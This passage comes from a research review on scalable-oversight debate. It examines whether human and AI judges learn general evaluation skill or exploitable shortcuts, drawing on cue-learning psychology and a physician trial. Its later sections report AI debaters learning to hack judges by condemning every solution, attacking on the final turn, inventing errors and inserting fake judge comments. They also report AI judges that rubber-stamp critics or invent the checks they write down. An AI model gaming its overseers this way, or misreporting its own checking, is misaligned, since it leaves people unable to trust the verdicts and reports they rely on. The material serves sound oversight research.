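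A firmer estimate comes from two further groups in the experiment, 232 people in all, who read and judged one debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Combining their pre-discussion judgments with those of the main debate group gives a sample of 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. The final figure has a standard error of less than three points, so it is clearly above chance. People can therefore gain something from debate without practising on a particular set of questions. The result doesn't show how much of experienced judges' accuracy in other studies comes from shortcuts, and it doesn't rule out the influence of preferences people already had, such as a liking for confident or detailed arguments.

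The related-subtopic test measures whether a belief about a technology carries over to another fact about it, rather than general oversight skill. Participants read a debate about, for example, American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, and then answered a question about an accident involving such an aircraft in 2000. Someone convinced that supersonic airliners had existed could work out the second answer from this belief. Carro and colleagues had also instructed the debaters to argue consistently with the general position behind their assigned statement. Testing whether the person had become a better judge would require a second debate on an unrelated topic.

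Even the transfer of belief is uncertain. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the different question asked after it. The final figure was not significantly above chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores in the two debate groups, 57.6% and 58.4%, as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval for the difference between those scores runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, which includes both complete transfer and none.

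## What practice with feedback teaches people in other judgment tasks

Few oversight experiments have given judges weeks of feedback and then changed the questions or the speakers. Psychologists have run similar tests on simpler judgments, such as forecasting imaginary weather or choosing shares. These experiments show what feedback can teach people and how quickly. The participants did not judge debates, so applying the results to oversight judges is an inference.

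### Learning which cues predict an outcome

*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* describes multiple-cue probability learning, in which people predict an outcome from several imperfect cues and learn after each attempt whether they were right. In a well-known version, the weather prediction task, a person sees one to three of four cards and predicts rain or sun. Each card usually goes with one kind of weather, but not always, so a sensible prediction can still be wrong.

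In *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022) replaced the cards with cartoon sea animals and gave 22 young adults 100 trials with feedback. Two animals were strong cues, with a validity of 80%, and two were weak cues, with a validity of 60%. Most participants relied mainly on the strong cues and secondarily on the weak ones. When both strong cues appeared together and predicted opposite outcomes, the weak cues did not affect participants' choices.

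Participants had little to gain from the weak cues. By the published trial counts, someone who followed one strong cue and ignored the other three cues would have matched the outcome in 80 of the 100 trials. Someone who made the best prediction for every combination of cues would have matched it in 84. A weak cue broke a tie between conflicting strong cues in only eight trials, and it was right in five of them. Similarly, a judge who has found one good cue would gain few correct answers by studying the rest of the debate, as long as the questions stay the same.

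People do use several cues at once when they have more practice or when the cues are closer in strength. An annotated bibliography from the Brunswik Society (2022) describes an early experiment in which ninth-grade students made predictions from three visual cues shown together. The students used the cues more successfully as the session went on, and relied on each cue in proportion to its validity. If oversight judges behave like this, a weak cue in the questions will have little influence on them.

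Beginners often start with a simpler strategy. According to *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*, Gluck, Shohamy and Myers found that about 80% to 90% of people doing the weather task first learned what each card meant alone, guessing whenever several cards appeared, and combined cards only later. In the sea-animal version, the simpler strategy would match the outcome about 60% of the time. The 80% to 90% figure may be too high. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues describe a later objection that the classification method counted people who guessed at random or switched between strategies as users of the simpler one.

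In three experiments with four cues, Lagnado and colleagues found that participants accurately described both the task and their own way of judging (*Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, 2006). This gives some support to the claim by judges in Khan and colleagues' study that they relied mostly on quotes. But in the study by Gluck and colleagues, people's own accounts did not always match the strategy that best fitted their answers. Reporting on four cues is also easier than reporting on everything in a debate transcript that might have influenced a verdict.

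The kind of feedback matters too. People who learn only whether each answer was right have to work out for themselves which outcome a cue favours. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three experiments in which further feedback could help when it let participants infer which outcome a cue favoured. The tips that the New York judges shared also provided this information. For example, a judge could learn from "Be wary of an AI speaker that quotes little" that sparse quoting is a reason for distrust.

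People also learn to save effort. Newell, Weston and Shanks asked 24 participants to choose the more profitable of two shares 180 times. They could buy up to six cues, each for a penny and with a validity between 65% and 90%, and they earned seven pence for each correct choice. Participants who bought all six cues made at most one penny on a choice, while those who guessed without buying any made 3.5 pence on average.

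Even so, most participants did not economise from the start. A reanalysis in *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) found that their early choices looked more like an attempt to weigh all the cues. With practice, more choices fitted the rule of taking the most valid cue that distinguishes the two shares and ignoring the rest. The change was fastest after the experimenters told participants how the cues ranked. By the end, 11 of the 24 participants most likely used this rule.

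Some people don't learn to drop a useless cue. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, describe a second experiment in the same series in which 38% of participants kept paying for one.

The New York judges also gave up points for information, so practice may have taught them to stop sooner, either because they evaluated the evidence better or because they used a shortcut. A judge who stops early also misses evidence that might have shown the shortcut to be wrong.

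In other ways the New York judges had a harder task. They had far fewer sessions to learn from than the 100 to 180 trials in the experiments with sea animals and shares. Those experiments also showed each cue separately, whereas a debate judge has to pick cues out of hundreds of words. Both differences should slow learning, though tips and sensible guesses about what might matter should speed it up.

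### Test-taking skill

Students can sometimes find the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from how it is written, without knowing the subject. The correct option may be longer than the others or repeat words from the question, or a wrong option may be absurd. These flaws are common even in professional examinations, and students who can exploit them may score higher than equally knowledgeable students who can't.

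The tricks don't always work, though. A student who applied every trick on the standard list would gain marks on some questions and lose them on others. Some flaws make a question easier, while others, such as confusing wording, make it harder. When researchers compare flawed and corrected versions of the same question, only some flaws have the effect that item-writing guides predict.

A test-taking trick can work on many tests. Writers of biology and history questions may both make the correct option the longest because they word it precisely, so a student who learns to pick the longest option in one subject can do the same in the other. The trick doesn't help with questions that have no options. Judges could learn a similar habit from QuALITY. It would still work on another multiple-choice dataset, where it would look like general oversight skill, but it would fail when a user asked an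 open question.

Feedback on tests can also teach people a more useful skill, which is judging how far to trust their partial knowledge. When a test allows blank answers and penalises wrong ones, people tend to leave too many questions blank. Telling them how many they should have left blank raises their scores, and the benefit can carry over to a new test, even one without feedback. This skill depends much less on the particular questions than a rule about option length does. The calibration game that Khan and colleagues gave their judges had a similar aim.

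Test-taking resembles oversight experiments mainly because both reuse questions from writers with similar habits. However, students rarely get feedback after every question, and no speaker tries to persuade them to choose a wrong answer. Test writers usually adapt slowly, by revising bad questions for the next examination, while QuALITY's writers could adapt faster, between rounds of writing.

### Lies and AI-written text

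Training people to detect lies is closer to consultancy, where a judge decides whether a lone speaker is telling the truth. Such training is also hard to evaluate, because trainees may pay more attention, try harder, or become more suspicious without learning anything valid.

A bogus-training control separates these effects from those of the course's content. One group learns cues that supposedly predict lying, a second takes an equally long and convincing course on cues that don't, and a third gets no training. In a made-up example, the three groups then score 58%, 57% and 54%. The first group beats the untrained group by four points, but only one of those points could come from the cues it learned. A test of the New York judges' tips could use the same control, teaching some new judges the real tips and others equally plausible false ones.

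Researchers also need to report accuracy on lies and truths separately. A trainee who becomes more suspicious will catch more lies but also reject more true statements, and in a balanced test the two effects can cancel out. The New York judges did better with dishonest AI consultants than with honest ones, which fits this pattern.

If the practice and test interviews feature the same people, trainees can learn how those people behave when they lie. This would be a protocol artifact, like recognising Ben's apologetic sentences in the invented debate. Testing trainees on unfamiliar speakers removes that advantage only if the interviewer and questions also change, because one interviewer's methods may prompt signs of lying that another's would not.

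People also have preconceptions about what an honest person looks like. Scholten's *The True Nature of the Congruence-Incongruence Effect and Varying Learning Trajectories*, which reports a pair of experiments with 258 participants, used a version of the weather task in which the cues were faces and the outcomes were "truth" and "lie". Trustworthy-looking faces predicted truth for some participants and lies for others, so the feedback matched the preconception for some and contradicted it for others. Nobody in the experiment lied, so it did not test lie detection. But the design could help distinguish judges' existing biases from cues they have learned, for example by rewarding some judges for trusting confident speakers and others for distrusting them.

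Spotting AI-written text raises a similar problem, and the models that produce the text keep changing. Someone may learn the phrases that one model often uses, and then its developer may replace it with a model that writes differently. Testing that person on more text from the first model would not reveal this problem.

An experiment shows that people may have little to base their judgments on before any training. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detector would analyse their text. Another 251 people then judged pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". The judges did not know that both writers had used the same chatbot.

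Judges picked the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. This differs significantly from 50% if every comparison is independent (*p* = 0.0002), but the comparisons involved only 41 pieces of writing. If each warned writer appeared equally often, judges could reach 54.2% by always choosing one of them and splitting evenly on the other 11. Tabach found no measurable difference between the two groups' texts. Most pieces were nearly word-for-word copies of the chatbot's output.

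The experiment measured untrained impressions and counted the warned writer, rather than a human author, as the "correct" choice. It therefore can't show whether practice carries over to new models or genres. It does show that judges can agree slightly more often than chance on which text seems human, even when every text was written with AI. Feedback rewarding those choices might have made judges confident in a cue unrelated to human authorship.

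### When a learned strategy stops paying

Bröder and Schiffer used another share-choosing game to test what happens when a shortcut people have learned stops working. Participants made 160 choices among three companies' shares, with four cues available at a cost. Following the single best cue paid most in one version of the game, while weighing several cues paid most in the other. Halfway through, the experimenters switched half of the participants to the version they had not yet played.

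In the first half, most people found the right approach for their version. Rieskamp's reanalysis classified 79% of people as following the best cue where that was the right approach, and 58% as weighing the cues where that was. The second half shows how well they adjusted.

| Best strategy in the first half | Best strategy in the second half | People using the best strategy in the second half |
|---|---|---|
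| Follow the best cue | Follow the best cue | 77% |
| Weigh the cues | Weigh the cues | 70% |
| Follow the best cue | Weigh the cues | 27% |
| Weigh the cues | Follow the best cue | 65% |

The third row is the most worrying for oversight. These participants had learned to rely on one cue and then needed to consider more evidence. Although they received feedback throughout, only 27% did so, compared with 70% of those who had needed to weigh the cues from the beginning.

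It is less certain that a simple habit is harder to break than a complicated one. Bröder and Schiffer's original analysis included more ways of weighing the cues and did not show the successful switch in the last row. Bröder and Newell even describe people who had learned to weigh cues as somewhat more likely to keep their old strategy. In each analysis, many people kept a strategy after it had stopped being the best one.

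Rieskamp explains this with a simple theory of learning. Each strategy *i* has an expectancy *q*(*i*), which starts from the person's initial preference and grows by the payoff whenever the person uses the strategy successfully. The probability of using it is its share of the total:

*P*(*i*) = *q*(*i*) / Σ*q*.

Suppose a judge has built up an expectancy of 60 for counting quotes and 20 for reading them, and each correct answer adds 1 to the expectancy of the method used. The judge therefore counts quotes on 75% of questions. New speakers then make the count worthless, so counting is right only half the time, while careful reading is still right 90% of the time. At first, counting still gains more expectancy per question (0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38) than reading does (0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23), because the judge uses it more. The judge would need about 600 more questions before reading became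 as likely as counting.

Real people seem to adapt faster than this. The participants in the third row changed slowly, but faster than the theory predicted, and Rieskamp then considered a version of the theory in which people gradually forget old experience. Still, two causes of delay in the theory could affect judges. Past success makes the old strategy look good for a long time, and people who rarely try the alternative have few chances to learn that it is better.

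Warnings may not help much. Half of the switched participants got a hint that the game had changed, but Bröder and Newell report that this only marginally reduced the problem. Moving people to a similar task also reduced it only marginally. This second result matters for transfer tests because it suggests that new questions won't necessarily prompt judges to abandon an old habit.

Another person's example may work better. In *Has The World Changed?*, participants learned to prefer one of four card decks and tended to stick with it after the payoffs changed, despite negative feedback. They were less likely to stick with it when choosing alongside another person who was usually right. A judge new to the experiment might help experienced colleagues in the same way, if those colleagues had not already passed on their tips to the new judge.

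People were more flexible in other experiments. *Learning in a changing environment* reports three experiments in which participants responded to both sudden and gradual changes in what the cues predicted, and had good insight into what they had learned. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* reports two more in which people adapted their learning to the kind of change they faced. When a task is entirely new, people are usually good at finding a suitable strategy. Across 11 such conditions reviewed by Bröder and Newell, the share of people who followed the best cue correlated strongly with the payoff for doing so (*r* = 0.83).

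These findings are compatible if the main obstacle is a lack of information about the alternatives. In a typical prediction task, every cue is visible on every trial, so a person can notice when a neglected cue starts to predict the outcome. In Bröder and Schiffer's game, people who bought one cue did not see the others. A judge who decides by counting quotes is closer to the players in that game, because the feedback does not show what the judge would have learned by reading carefully.

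People also have to realise that a change is possible. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, repeated an experiment in which the odds could suddenly jump, but told participants less about how it worked. Questionnaires showed that these participants never became aware of the jumps. Oversight judges may likewise assume that a new AI speaker has the same weaknesses as the last one.

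In all these experiments, the conditions changed without regard to what any participant had learned. A speaker defending a wrong answer, however, has a reason to find out which cue the judge trusts and then fake it. This could make the cue fail sooner and more completely than a random change would. If the judge is told the correct answers, the failure could also be easier to notice, because a cue that is usually wrong leads to more unexpected errors than one that is useless.

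### Physicians and a failing AI

Without feedback, a judge has to detect the failure some other way. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether physicians could do this. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. They also saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system with 96% accuracy.

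The researchers had in fact set the recommendations by hand, so that they were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture that did not match the sound, as a sign that something was wrong. The published procedure does not include telling participants whether their answers were right.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected every recommendation would have scored 100%. Participants instead gave the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. They would have made only some of these mistakes without the AI. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the recommendation, and these first answers did not get significantly worse over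 the four blocks. In each of the last three blocks, accuracy was lower with the AI than without it.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability when asked open questions afterwards. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

Even without feedback, participants had evidence of the AI's decline. A physician who classified 75% of heart sounds correctly, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI about three times in the first ten recordings and seven or eight times in the last ten. But physicians couldn't tell from a disagreement alone who was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves.

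In the last block, people who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that answering first lowers scores. The result still counts against the idea that making people think for themselves first is enough to stop them from deferring to the AI.

The trial shows how the deference rule from the oversight studies can fail, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts that people learn through reward. Participants trusted the AI because of what the researchers told them, and they had only ten recordings in which it was mostly right. Trust built over months of correct recommendations might be harder to undermine. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order, and no comparison group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so tiredness or the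 order of the recordings could also have contributed to the result.

The AI in the trial also gave no reasons and did not adapt to the physicians, who could examine the evidence themselves. Debate judges hear arguments but can't read the hidden story, so they are less likely to notice on their own that a trusted cue has failed, though an opposing debater might point it out.

Feedback might have helped the physicians, though perhaps less than hoped. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

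## What trained AI judges show about learned shortcuts

Researchers can show an AI judge the same debate as often as they like, with and without a suspected cue. They cannot do this with a person, who would remember the first reading. This is one reason many studies use AI models in place of people, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) does explicitly. Using AI judges also makes large samples affordable. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI judges.

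However, an ordinary AI judge does not learn from one case to the next, because its weights stay fixed and it starts each transcript with no memory of the last. Its preferences come from earlier training, so they resemble the biases that people bring to their first session. It can learn a shortcut from an experiment only if someone adds solved examples to its prompt or trains it further. Further training can teach it weaker cues than a person could find. By the earlier rule of thumb, 569 cases are enough to establish a cue with a validity of 54%, while a New York judge's sessions are enough only for a cue with a validity of about 70%.

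### Length, position and quotes

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested AI judges for several biases. In one tournament, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debated 291 QuALITY questions in speeches of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Longer speeches won more often. Khan and colleagues treat this as a bias toward wordiness, but a 300-word speech can also contain more evidence than a 100-word one.

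Swapping the order of the two answers is a cleaner test because the arguments stay the same. Some verdicts changed with the order, most often GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when its verdict changed, as expected if it used position only when unsure. But in some of these cases it was more than 98% confident, so an AI judge's high confidence is weak evidence that the arguments decided the verdict.

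GPT-4-Turbo judged best from quotes alone and worst from arguments alone. Khan and colleagues explain that a speaker with the wrong answer can lie in an argument but not in a verified quote. The judge may have weighed the content of the quotes, but it would also have done well by counting them if the stories contained more quotable support for the correct answers. Giving both sides the same number of quotes would help distinguish these explanations.

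### Learning labels or learning reasons

Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge, using 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. One version learned to give only the letter of the correct answer, and its accuracy rose to about that of Claude 2.1 without fine-tuning. Another version learned to write out the human judge's reasoning first, and its accuracy fell.

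Human judges often revealed which answer they favoured in their last message to the speakers, and they were usually right. The researchers had to remove this cue from the examples before training, because a model could otherwise have learned to copy the judges' answers without reading the debate.

Other cues may have remained. Training on labels rewards a model for using anything that predicts the correct letter, including the wording of the options, the number of quotes or a speaker's style. If the first version improved by learning such cues, the gain would shrink with new question writers and speakers. A model trained on reasons is less free to use these cues because it also has to explain the evidence.

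Khan and colleagues instead believe that deliberation is difficult for language models, and that imitating human reasoning prevents a model from learning to deliberate efficiently in its own way. GPT-3.5-Turbo did seem to find deliberation difficult, since its accuracy as a judge dropped when debates went beyond two rounds. Their explanation accounts for the harm from imitating people, but not for what the other version learned from the labels. Both explanations could be true. Training a third version on the same questions and labels, but without the speeches, would show how much of the gain came from the wording of the questions and answers.

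A related experiment suggests that solved examples can help without teaching a shortcut. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by up to six percentage points when its prompt included a few solved debates. Four examples are far too few to teach an imperfect cue. The gain was also about the same when human judges had got all the example debates wrong. Any cue that misled those judges would have pointed to the wrong answer in these debates, so the examples probably helped by making the task clearer. With more than four of these misleading debates, accuracy began to fall, perhaps because the model had started to learn from whatever had misled people.

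In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a newer model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned from labels to classify mathematical solutions accurately as correct or incorrect. It reasoned privately before each classification and was rewarded when the classification was correct. This fits Khan and colleagues' view that a model does better when it can develop its own way of deliberating. But all the solutions came from one fixed model, so the judge may also have learned what that model's mistakes look like.

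As the 2026 examples given earlier show, newer judges can still favour long text and whichever option comes first.

### When debaters train against the judge

So far, the speakers have not adapted to the judge. In debate training, developers reward speakers for winning, so a speaker that happens to trigger the judge's shortcut learns to do it again. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases.

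Suppose half of all answers are correct, and an untrained critic strongly attacks 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. A judge who rejects an answer whenever the critic strongly attacks it is right 80% of the time. But training rewards the critic when the judge rejects an answer, so the critic learns to attack every answer strongly. The same judge then rejects everything and is right only half the time. In a debate between two assigned answers, both speakers could similarly learn to use as many quotes as the rules allow, and the number of quotes would no longer help the judge. If the speaker with the wrong answer pads its speeches more, a higher count points to the wrong answer, as in the earlier calculation.

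*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to the critic example. One model was trained both to propose solutions to competition mathematics problems and to criticise them, with a weaker model as the judge. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. When it had two turns, it often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge made the same kind of error, but more gradually and less often. The published curves come from a single training run per protocol, so the timing may not be typical.

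The proposed solutions nevertheless became more accurate. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem, so a judge that rejects almost everything can still guide training if it rejects correct attempts slightly less often than incorrect ones. Such a judge is little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular solution is correct.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a better result for debate. The researchers first trained a model to win a weaker judge's approval without a critic. The judge approved more and more solutions, but the share of correct solutions eventually fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

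The judge remained reliable for much longer when a critic was trained alongside the proposer and limited to short critiques. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. A judge that had relied on concessions would therefore have lost a useful cue. The researchers think that, without limits on the speakers, training would probably lead them to exploit the judge by default.

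In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions at once. The proposer exploited this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This supports the earlier suggestion that comparison makes some shortcuts more useful.

Letting the proposer answer the critic helped when the researchers weakened the judge further. When the proposer could not reply, the critic often invented quotes or errors and easily persuaded the judge. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the proposer could reply, although both speakers also used emphatic language to persuade it.

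The two teams may have got different results because they used different tasks. The second study points out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, which left it less to learn about mathematics. But the studies also used different models, judges and limits on the speakers, so neither result shows what debate training does in general.

Debaters can exploit a judge without being trained to. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, researchers generated many answers to each question and favoured those that a weak judge rated highest. On coding problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On visual logic puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic prevented the loss on coding problems, but choosing the most persuasive critiques did not clearly help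 further. The experiment used only 28 questions across three domains.

Optimising for persuasion can make judges more accurate when it helps the correct side more. Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of several drafts and found that AI judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Word limits and verified quotes in their experiment made it harder for the side with the wrong answer to win through length or made-up quotes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters on QuALITY also raised an AI judge's accuracy.

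A consistent error by the judge is harder to fix. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and suggests that a more varied jury might reduce the risk. Using another copy of the same model as the judge adds little variety. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown is an unreliable measure of correctness, so training a model on its own verdicts can make its answers more convincing but no more correct.

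### Checking a critique or trusting it

A judge can use a critique to find a specific claim to check, or simply take the critic's word for it. Taking the critic's word works as long as the critic is usually right, so in ordinary cases it is hard to distinguish from real evaluation.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether AI judges did their own checking. The critic in their experiments could agree or disagree with a proposed solution, and the judge could see the whole task. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy, and how often the judge ran its own check when its verdict was right.

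| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

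Debate helped the three judges that kept checking. But their critics were also clearly better than the judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, while the other two critics were not. Five pairs are too few to tell which difference mattered more. The gain also depended on the judge's prompt, falling from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the first pair when the prompt was simpler.

The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, describes a case in which checking worked. A program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is five, but the program did not rule out a total of three. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum and gave an example that broke the program, the judge worked through the example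 and rejected the program.

In another case, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge's table of checks listed a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and the judge accepted the program with high confidence. Judges can invent the checks they write down, so counting written checks can overstate how much real checking took place. The same caution applies to people whose explanations cite evidence.

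In their June rewrite of the post, Elasky and colleagues (2026) compared recall between cases where the critic was right and cases where the critic was wrong. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies correctly.

| Debater and judge | Judge's recall when the critic was right | When the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
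| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Elasky and colleagues now suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better critic's opinion. Even the larger Qwen judge, which had nearly always seemed to check, did much worse when its critic was wrong. But a judge that only copied its critic would have scored 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. The drop could also come from hard questions that both models get wrong, especially since each judge came from the same family as its critic. Showing the judge the same solution twice, with a critic arguing for it and then against it, would measure the critic's influence more directly.

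### Where people and AI judges differ

People and AI judges have behaved differently on the same transcripts. In Khan and colleagues' main test, AI judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, and people reached 88%. Unlike the people, the AI judges were overconfident. Letting the judge take part in the debate lowered AI judges' accuracy but left human accuracy unchanged.

Combining votes also helped people more than it helped GPT-4-Turbo. A majority vote of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts reduced its errors in debate by 19%, whereas combining up to six human votes removed more than half of the errors. The human judges had the advantage of different transcripts, but repeated verdicts from one model are also likely to share its biases.

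Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, whereas people started near chance, so the models had less to learn from debate and more chances to be misled by it.

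Instructing AI judges to hold a false belief did not make them a reliable model of people either. With this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. Carro and colleagues note that the judges may have had trouble following instructions both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change it if the evidence was strong enough.

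The finding most likely to apply to people is that speakers can learn to exploit a stable weakness in a judge. The weakness only has to affect who wins, and its origin doesn't matter. It is less certain that people would also check less after reading a critique, although the physicians who followed a failing AI show that expertise alone doesn't stop people from deferring.

Speakers would need much longer to learn a human judge's weaknesses directly than an AI judge's. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates per training step, or about 51,000 over 100 steps, while Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments in their whole study. Human judges who receive feedback might also notice that a cue has stopped working, which a fixed AI judge cannot do.

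Training an AI judge on human verdicts could remove both protections. Wells and colleagues suggest that developers could fine-tune an AI judge to agree with people on a small set of debates, then use it to judge many more. If those people had learned to trust the side with more quotes, the AI judge could learn the same preference. Debaters could then exploit this preference in thousands of debates that no person reads.

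## Tests that separate general skill from learned shortcuts

Researchers can use four tests to find out whether practice taught a judge to evaluate arguments or to follow a cue. They can model verdicts using surface cues alone, write questions on which a cue points to the wrong answer, test judges on new material, and compare practised judges with newcomers. In each test, a result that suggests a shortcut can have another cause, so the tests work best in combination.

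### Predicting verdicts from surface cues

A cue-only model uses only features that a program can measure and ignores what the speakers argue. For each debate, a researcher records how the two sides differ in features such as words written, characters quoted and speaking order. One regression predicts the correct answer from these differences, and another predicts the judge's choice. Liu and colleagues suggest adding features such as jargon density and citation quality, which might reveal particular biases.

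Judgment psychologists combine the two regressions in the lens model equation, which dates from 1964:

*r*ₐ = *G R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²)).

The first part is the agreement between the judge's answers and the truth that the listed cues account for, and the second is the rest of the agreement. The averages in the table come from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which collected results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers.

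| Term | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ (achievement) | Correlation between the judgments and the truth | 0.55 |
| *R*ₑ (predictability) | How well the listed cues, optimally weighted, predict the truth | 0.79 |
| *R*ₛ (consistency) | How well the same cues predict the judgments | 0.80 |
| *G* (matching) | Correlation between the two regressions' predictions | 0.81 |
| *C* (leftover agreement) | Correlation between what the two regressions fail to explain | 0.05 |

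*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the terms with a study in which physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. *R*ₑ measures how well features of the slides predict patients' survival time, and *R*ₛ measures how well the same features predict the physicians' judgments. Achievement was almost exactly zero.

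The terms have a different interpretation in a debate experiment. Physicians are supposed to use the features of a slide, so a low *R*ₛ suggests that they use them inconsistently. The cues in a cue-only model are deliberately superficial, so a low *R*ₛ may mean that the judge is reading the arguments. *C* then reflects real evaluation, together with any cue that the researcher forgot to list. Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves, as debate judges do, but only 0.03 when experimenters supplied them. They infer that people in the first group used information missing from the researchers' models.

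A judge's choices can correlate with a cue that the judge doesn't use. In an invented example, Ines and Tom are both right in 80% of debates, and the side that quotes more is also right in 80%. With two balanced options, 80% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 with the correct answer. Ines always picks the side that quotes more, so her *R*ₛ is 1 and the cue accounts for her whole achievement of 0.6. Tom never counts quotes and is equally accurate whichever side quotes more. He still picks the side with more quotes in 68% of debates (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because he and the cue both tend to be right. His *R*ₛ is therefore 0.36 and his *C* is about 0.51, and the equation attributes 0.22 of his achievement to the cue although he never used it.

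Tom is right in 80% of the debates where the side with more quotes is wrong, and Ines is right in none of them. But real debates of this kind may also have the weakest evidence, which would make them harder even for Tom.

Regressions also fit noise. In a sample the size of the 154 human debates from New York, ten worthless features would typically produce an *R*ₑ or *R*ₛ of about 0.25. Researchers should therefore fit the model on some debates and test it on others, keeping all debates about the same story together. Laubrock (2026) took this precaution in *Represented but misread*, a study of how AI models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The analysis kept each human text with the AI texts derived from it, so recognising a topic could not help.

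Fitting the second regression separately to early and late sessions would help distinguish a learned shortcut, whose effect should grow with practice, from an existing bias. Even then, the model describes only the verdicts, not the reasoning behind them. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* reports a similar criticism, that lens model research came to focus on how accurate people's judgments are instead of how people reach them.

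### Questions on which the cue is wrong

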